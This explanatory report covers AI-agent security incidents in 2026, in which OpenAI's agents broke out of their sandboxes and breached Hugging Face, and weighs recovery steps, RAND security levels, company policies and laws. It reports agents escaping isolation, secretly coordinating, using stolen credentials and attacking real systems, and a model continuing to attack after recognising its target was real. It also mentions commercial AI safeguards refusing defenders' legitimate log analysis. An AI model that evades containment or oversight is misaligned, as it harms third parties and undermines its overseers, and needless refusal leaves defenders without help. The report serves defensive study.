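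Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left in an outside account, and made a routine request for Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it already had, and that OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same incident, a connection the monitoring had missed.

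OpenAI then had to stop the models themselves. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the model family involved and locked away its weights. They found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. An AI company needs an inventory of where each copy of a model is running, just as it needs an inventory of its credentials.

### Rotation and rebuilding at Hugging Face

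Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a recovery that closely followed the sequence set out earlier. The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the intruder's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to rotate their access tokens. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so Hugging Face changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

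Staff struggled to decide what to rebuild because the agents had scattered code from their tests across the company's machines, and it was hard to tell apart from genuine malware. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt any system it had doubts about, around a third of its infrastructure. An author of the industry's first post-mortem, quoted by the SANS Institute, argues that rebuilding from known clean copies is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence that may be misleading. That is good advice for restoring service, but investigators still need to reconstruct some of the attack to learn which credentials the intruder copied, because a rebuilt server will accept a stolen credential that nobody has revoked.

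Hugging Face used AI to work through the logs in hours instead of days. Commercial AI services blocked its requests to analyse the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to investigate this way should set up and test such a model in advance.

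### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, which separate them more strictly from the underlying computer than the containers it used before. Two independent layers of network isolation surround the agents, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these agents can reach. It prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system, and has added controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

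The second layer adds little protection if the same administrator credential can change both, because anyone who steals it can defeat both. OpenAI's report doesn't specify who holds the credentials for each layer, so outsiders can't tell how independent the layers are.

High-risk workloads may also still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task needs it. In May, agents reached the internet through an earlier version of that service and through the package service. Stored copies are much safer than live access, but the isolation still depends on nobody finding a way to turn the service into a live internet connection.

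OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the intrusion at Hugging Face, which took several hours to spread, but would be too slow to stop an agent from sending out the example company's weights over a fast connection. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, but detecting a known incident in a test is easier than detecting a new one.

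An early test of the changes had mixed results. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit in which the state alleges that an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is correct, detection had improved greatly since July, and the weak point was now the delay between an alert and a stop. OpenAI had said in August that it was still working on a way to end tests automatically when staff don't respond.

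OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software it uses for its products. These results are preliminary, and some risk remains when many agents run at once. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the lawsuit's claim that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredth of that is seven, and one agent with a working credential may be enough for an attack. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, concluded from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that instructions alone can't reliably contain agents. It recommends stronger network isolation and credentials with narrow permissions, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

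### New flaws or neglected basics

OpenAI attributes the incident to unexpected coordination among its agents, previously unknown software flaws, and indirect network paths. It first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now also describes it as misalignment, because the models tried to solve hard tasks using methods their developers didn't want.

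Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It points out that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The contrast is accurate but somewhat flattering to Anthropic, because the open path meant its environment was less isolated to begin with, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic deserves credit for searching its old records and publishing what it found, since two of the victims had noticed nothing.

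Critics put more weight on the warnings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, stresses that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's chronology treats these as separate events. One team noticed forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff decided on 27 June not to stop the tests. That makes the failure look more like poor communication than a single reckless decision, but the on-call staff already knew in June that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

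When California's attorney general announced the lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, he argued that the attack was foreseeable because the company ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. No court has tested these claims. In August, Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the main American computer-crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the internet in 1988. A criminal case would probably be hard to prove, since nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

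The critics are largely right about the basics. RAND's catalogue recommends a separate token with minimal privileges for each application, and keeping untrusted programs away from anything with internet access is a much older idea. A previously unknown flaw explains how the agents got past the package service, but not why that service was connected to the internet or why OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding an administrator-level compromise. Anthropic's mistake was even simpler, since a single connection test on the right machine would have exposed it.

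But good basic practice might not have been enough. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reviewed by hundreds of corporate security chiefs, argues that basic security practices alone can't stop autonomous agents, and advises companies to treat each agent as a privileged insider with strict limits. Even a company that installs every update on the day of release is exposed to flaws that nobody has reported, and OpenAI's agents found several such flaws within weeks. Isolation for such agents has to hold even after they have taken over the nearest service.

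It is also hard to judge how often isolation fails, because most of the evidence comes from the developers. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's brief list. OpenAI published its full report a month later. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those incidents public. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks. If the allegation is true, the public record covers about a third of OpenAI's known cases, and any failure rate based on that record would be far too low.

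## How much protection is recommended, and for which systems

Every measure described so far takes money or time, or makes a system less convenient to use, and few systems need all of them. How much protection a system needs depends on who might attack it and how much harm a successful attack would do. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels that match protection to attackers, and several later proposals build on them. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not as a pass-or-fail standard for companies.

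### RAND's five levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who may reach the weights | How they sign in | How far the network is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Groups of employees who need them, with a log of each access | A password plus a texted code or an app | An ordinary firewall, with the weights usually in cloud storage |
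| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate attempts | The relevant development team | A hardware key, used again after about a minute | Access only from the internal network, with no weights on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 100 people with limited output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | As SL2, with permissions that expire | Dedicated machines and limits on what some interfaces send out |
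| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | As SL3, but no one person or pair can enter the site without further approval | Random passwords and keys of at least 128 bits | Physically separate machines, with hardware limits on all outgoing traffic |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | People who never work with the system alone | Keys that nobody can recover if they are lost | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that can't release the weights |

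SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, applied everywhere. It doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. One of its examples, changing passwords every several months, is out of date because NIST now prohibits this for passwords that people choose.

The limits of 100, 50 and 20 people at SL3 are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. At the 2% yearly chance of theft per person used earlier, the chance that at least one credential is stolen in a year is 87% with 100 people and 33% with 20. Limiting access to this many people is therefore not enough on its own, and SL3 also restricts what each credential allows. Most researchers would have access only through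 the copy-resistant software mentioned earlier, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve any full copy.

RAND's example figures for that software are inconsistent. RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights, but also allowing each researcher 1 gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts. A single researcher could then take out 1.2% of a 1-terabyte model in a year, and 50 could take out 60%. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full size, or 100 gigabytes here. Collecting that much would take more than eight years with one account, but two months with all 50. A company should therefore limit the total as well as each researcher's share.

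At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit on all outgoing traffic of about 5% of the weights per year. For a 1-terabyte model, this is roughly 13 kilobits, or 400 tokens, a second. Twenty researchers reading 20 tokens a second each would use all of it, and a public service that produces a million tokens a second would need 2,500 times as much. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and very harmful to it. By these figures, the limit would be compatible with the normal work of a small research team but not with running a public service. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

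The SL5 rule on keys reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of lockout. If the company loses the key, it loses the data. On the earlier figures, the chance of losing the key each year is 5% with one holder, but 0.12% if the key is split so that any three of five holders can reconstruct it. A company that adopts this rule should therefore split the key among several people first.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few were starting on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. She said the estimate was her own, since companies don't publish their levels. The estimate is now old, and the break-ins of 2026 show that even leading developers had gaps in basic practice.

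### A hospital's rented assistant

Suppose a hospital rents an AI assistant that summarises patients' records. The supplier holds the weights, so the hospital has none to protect. Its main risks are that a thief reads patients' records through the assistant, or that staff can't use the assistant when they need it.

The few administrators who decide which records the assistant can read should have hardware keys. Each staff member should have a named account that stops working when they leave. A firewall should let the assistant's software connect only to the records system and the supplier. The hospital also needs a procedure for working without the assistant, because it can't repair the supplier's service itself.

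Applying SL2's sign-in rule to everyone would take more time than the added protection is worth. A nurse who consults the assistant 40 times in a shift and needs ten seconds to touch a key each time would spend nearly seven minutes per shift signing in. For 500 nurses, that is about 56 hours of work a day. Touching a key once at the start of the shift and using a screen that locks quickly would give most of the benefit.

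An air gap isn't possible with a rented service. The hospital could run a model with public weights on its own machines, which would keep the records inside the building, but it would need staff to maintain and secure those machines. A large hospital might find this worthwhile, but a small one would probably secure its machines less well than the supplier secures its own.

### A company's own model with agents that browse

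The example company holds its own weights, and its agents read web pages that anyone can write. An allowlist can't cover the whole web, so the company should separate browsing from the model. The browser can run on a machine that has no credentials for the weights and exchanges only text with the model server. If 1,000 agents each send 50 tokens a second to their browsers, a limit of 2 megabits a second is enough. At that rate, a thief would need more than 11 days to send out a copy of the weights compressed to a quarter of its size.

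The company also needs a separate token for each agent, two-person approval for copying weights, and a way for any administrator to stop the machines. These measures are cheap, but the full SL3 benchmark is expensive because RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. At $250,000 each, 24 people cost $6 million a year. If a theft would cost $50 million, the team is worth its cost only if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points. A small company should probably adopt SL3's narrow interfaces and limits on copying long before it hires a team of that size.

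If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, its weights need more protection than the company's own losses would justify, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If the company has only lightly adapted a model that anyone can download, the weights need little protection, and the money is better spent on protecting customers' data and the agents' credentials.

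### A laboratory that automates AI research

A laboratory whose model does much of its AI research has the most to lose from an attack. A thief would gain both the model and the means to build better ones, and a saboteur could set the laboratory back by corrupting the model. Thiergart and colleagues call protecting such a laboratory the main use case for SL5. They expect attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

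Such a laboratory should already meet SL3, move its best models onto physically separate machines with hardware limits on outgoing data, and treat the models as possible insider threats. It should also start designing the buildings it would need for SL5. Serving customers from the same machines would not be worthwhile, because a public service needs to send out far more data than SL4 allows. Moving every employee and every small experiment into the isolated site would be wasteful, since most of that work doesn't need the weights.

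### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to stricter safeguards, including protection against the theft of model weights, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security.

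Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets goals for the company, regular Risk Reports, and an appendix on commitments that relate to what competitors do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

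Later versions added some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, though reviewers can check only what the company gives them access to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security as one of the barriers against a misaligned model. It also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can't replace an outsider's.

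The Roadmap shows how self-reporting works in practice. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological misuse and compared it with the work of outside testers. Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and judged the result. It may well have judged fairly, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

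ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that, after the 2026 incidents, Anthropic said it was blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach the weights. If Anthropic published the number of these accounts each year, outsiders could compare it with RAND's limits without learning anything useful to a thief.

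OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development for a model with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 for models that could automate AI research. Amazon says its Nitro servers are designed so that its own operators cannot log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. This protects a customer's weights from Amazon's staff, but not from a thief who has the customer's credentials.

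In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' published policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores using existing practices. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. It also scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company with strong security and a vague policy would score badly.

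Vague wording is still a problem because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A promise that no more than 20 people can copy the weights would be much easier to audit than a promise of "appropriate" access control.

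### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A developer can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the code, signatories state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. For unreleased weights, the code lists measures such as encryption, multi-factor sign-in, access reviews at least every six months, and limits on output, but signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code exempts a model from these security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one.

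California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a precise limit is easier to break.

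New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California allows 15 days for most incidents. Repeated violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. None of the three laws requires a developer to meet a particular RAND level. The European code comes closest to prescribing specific measures, while the American laws mainly require companies to publish their plans and follow them.

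A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the cost of security. If a laboratory could save $50 million a year by neglecting its framework, even ten such fines would not deter it. Harm to its reputation might deter it, but only if somebody discovered the neglect.

### The case for starting on SL5 now

Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force doesn't ask every developer to operate at that level today. They argue for preparing early because shielded buildings take time to plan and build, and chipmakers need years to add security features. If a laboratory waits until the danger is obvious, the next generation of chips will already have been designed without those features.

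The best evidence for this view is the design of AI chips. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a separate host processor for part of their protection, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attacks. No amount of money spent in the last six months could fix either weakness. The draft's timetable for the danger is weaker evidence because it relies on forecasts by AI companies, including OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

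Preparing for SL5 can be worthwhile even if the laboratory never needs it. Suppose preparation costs $300 million and there is a one-in-three chance that the laboratory will need SL5 by 2029. Preparation pays for itself if it would prevent at least $900 million in losses when SL5 is needed. But a laboratory that builds to a first draft may build the wrong thing. Designing the site and negotiating with chipmakers are sensible first steps because they cost much less than construction.

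### What a company cannot do alone

Others doubt that any company can reach SL5 by itself. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using standard products and methods. It thought SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force partly agrees, because it has doubts about private vetting. Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, needs industry and government to work together. She also said that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff are not American citizens and can't be replaced.

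The experts RAND interviewed disagreed even about whether the top level is meaningful. At the extremes, some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. No public test settles the matter. Stuxnet shows that a state can get past an air gap, but that attack took careful preparation. A defence that makes an attack take years may be enough to protect a model that will be obsolete by then.

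Cost is a stronger argument for government help. Suppose a theft would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $500 million, and a measure costing $10 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. The measure would save the company only $2.5 million a year on average, so the company won't pay for it, even though it would save society as a whole $27.5 million. Thiergart suggested that governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach SL4 or SL5. Public money would also give governments more influence over who controls the models, which is a danger if a head of state might misuse them.

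Competition adds to the burden, because a company that slows down for security may lose its lead. Even so, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. One company has accepted a substantial delay on its own, but this doesn't show that it could bear the burden of SL5.

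### Know-how that leaves in people's heads

A laboratory's methods can be stolen even if its model weights are perfectly protected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines the theft of "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A thief who steals a model's weights can use that model at once, but one who learns how to train models more efficiently can apply the method to every model they build afterwards, as long as they have the computers, data and engineers.

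The report cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained a year's progress could match a model's performance using roughly a third of the computing power. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to explain over the phone.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such knowledge. Their experts thought that even amateurs could exploit several of them, including exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems and former employees. The report proposes five insight security levels to match the levels for weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it:

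- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At the third, the company formally defines compartments and decides who may enter each one.
- At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff accept limits on travel and remote work.
- At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site.

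The upper levels could seriously harm research, because useful ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A laboratory that separated its specialists in data from those in training methods might protect the secrets of both groups but make fewer discoveries. The report acknowledges this harm but doesn't measure it. Its estimates come from 20 experts, only one of whom was listed as having expertise in AI research, so the people whose work would be most affected had little say. The experts also disagreed about shielded rooms and similar physical measures. Those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that they were worth the money.

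Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to protect the weights first, even though the exposure of know-how is sometimes a reason to spend less on protecting them. This is partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company can then choose a lower level of protection for its methods than for its weights. This makes sense for a technique that competitors will discover within weeks, but much less sense for one that could give a rival an advantage for years.

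According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This will make code and documents harder to copy, but it won't stop a researcher from describing an idea to a friend, or from taking a job with a competitor and using what they remember.
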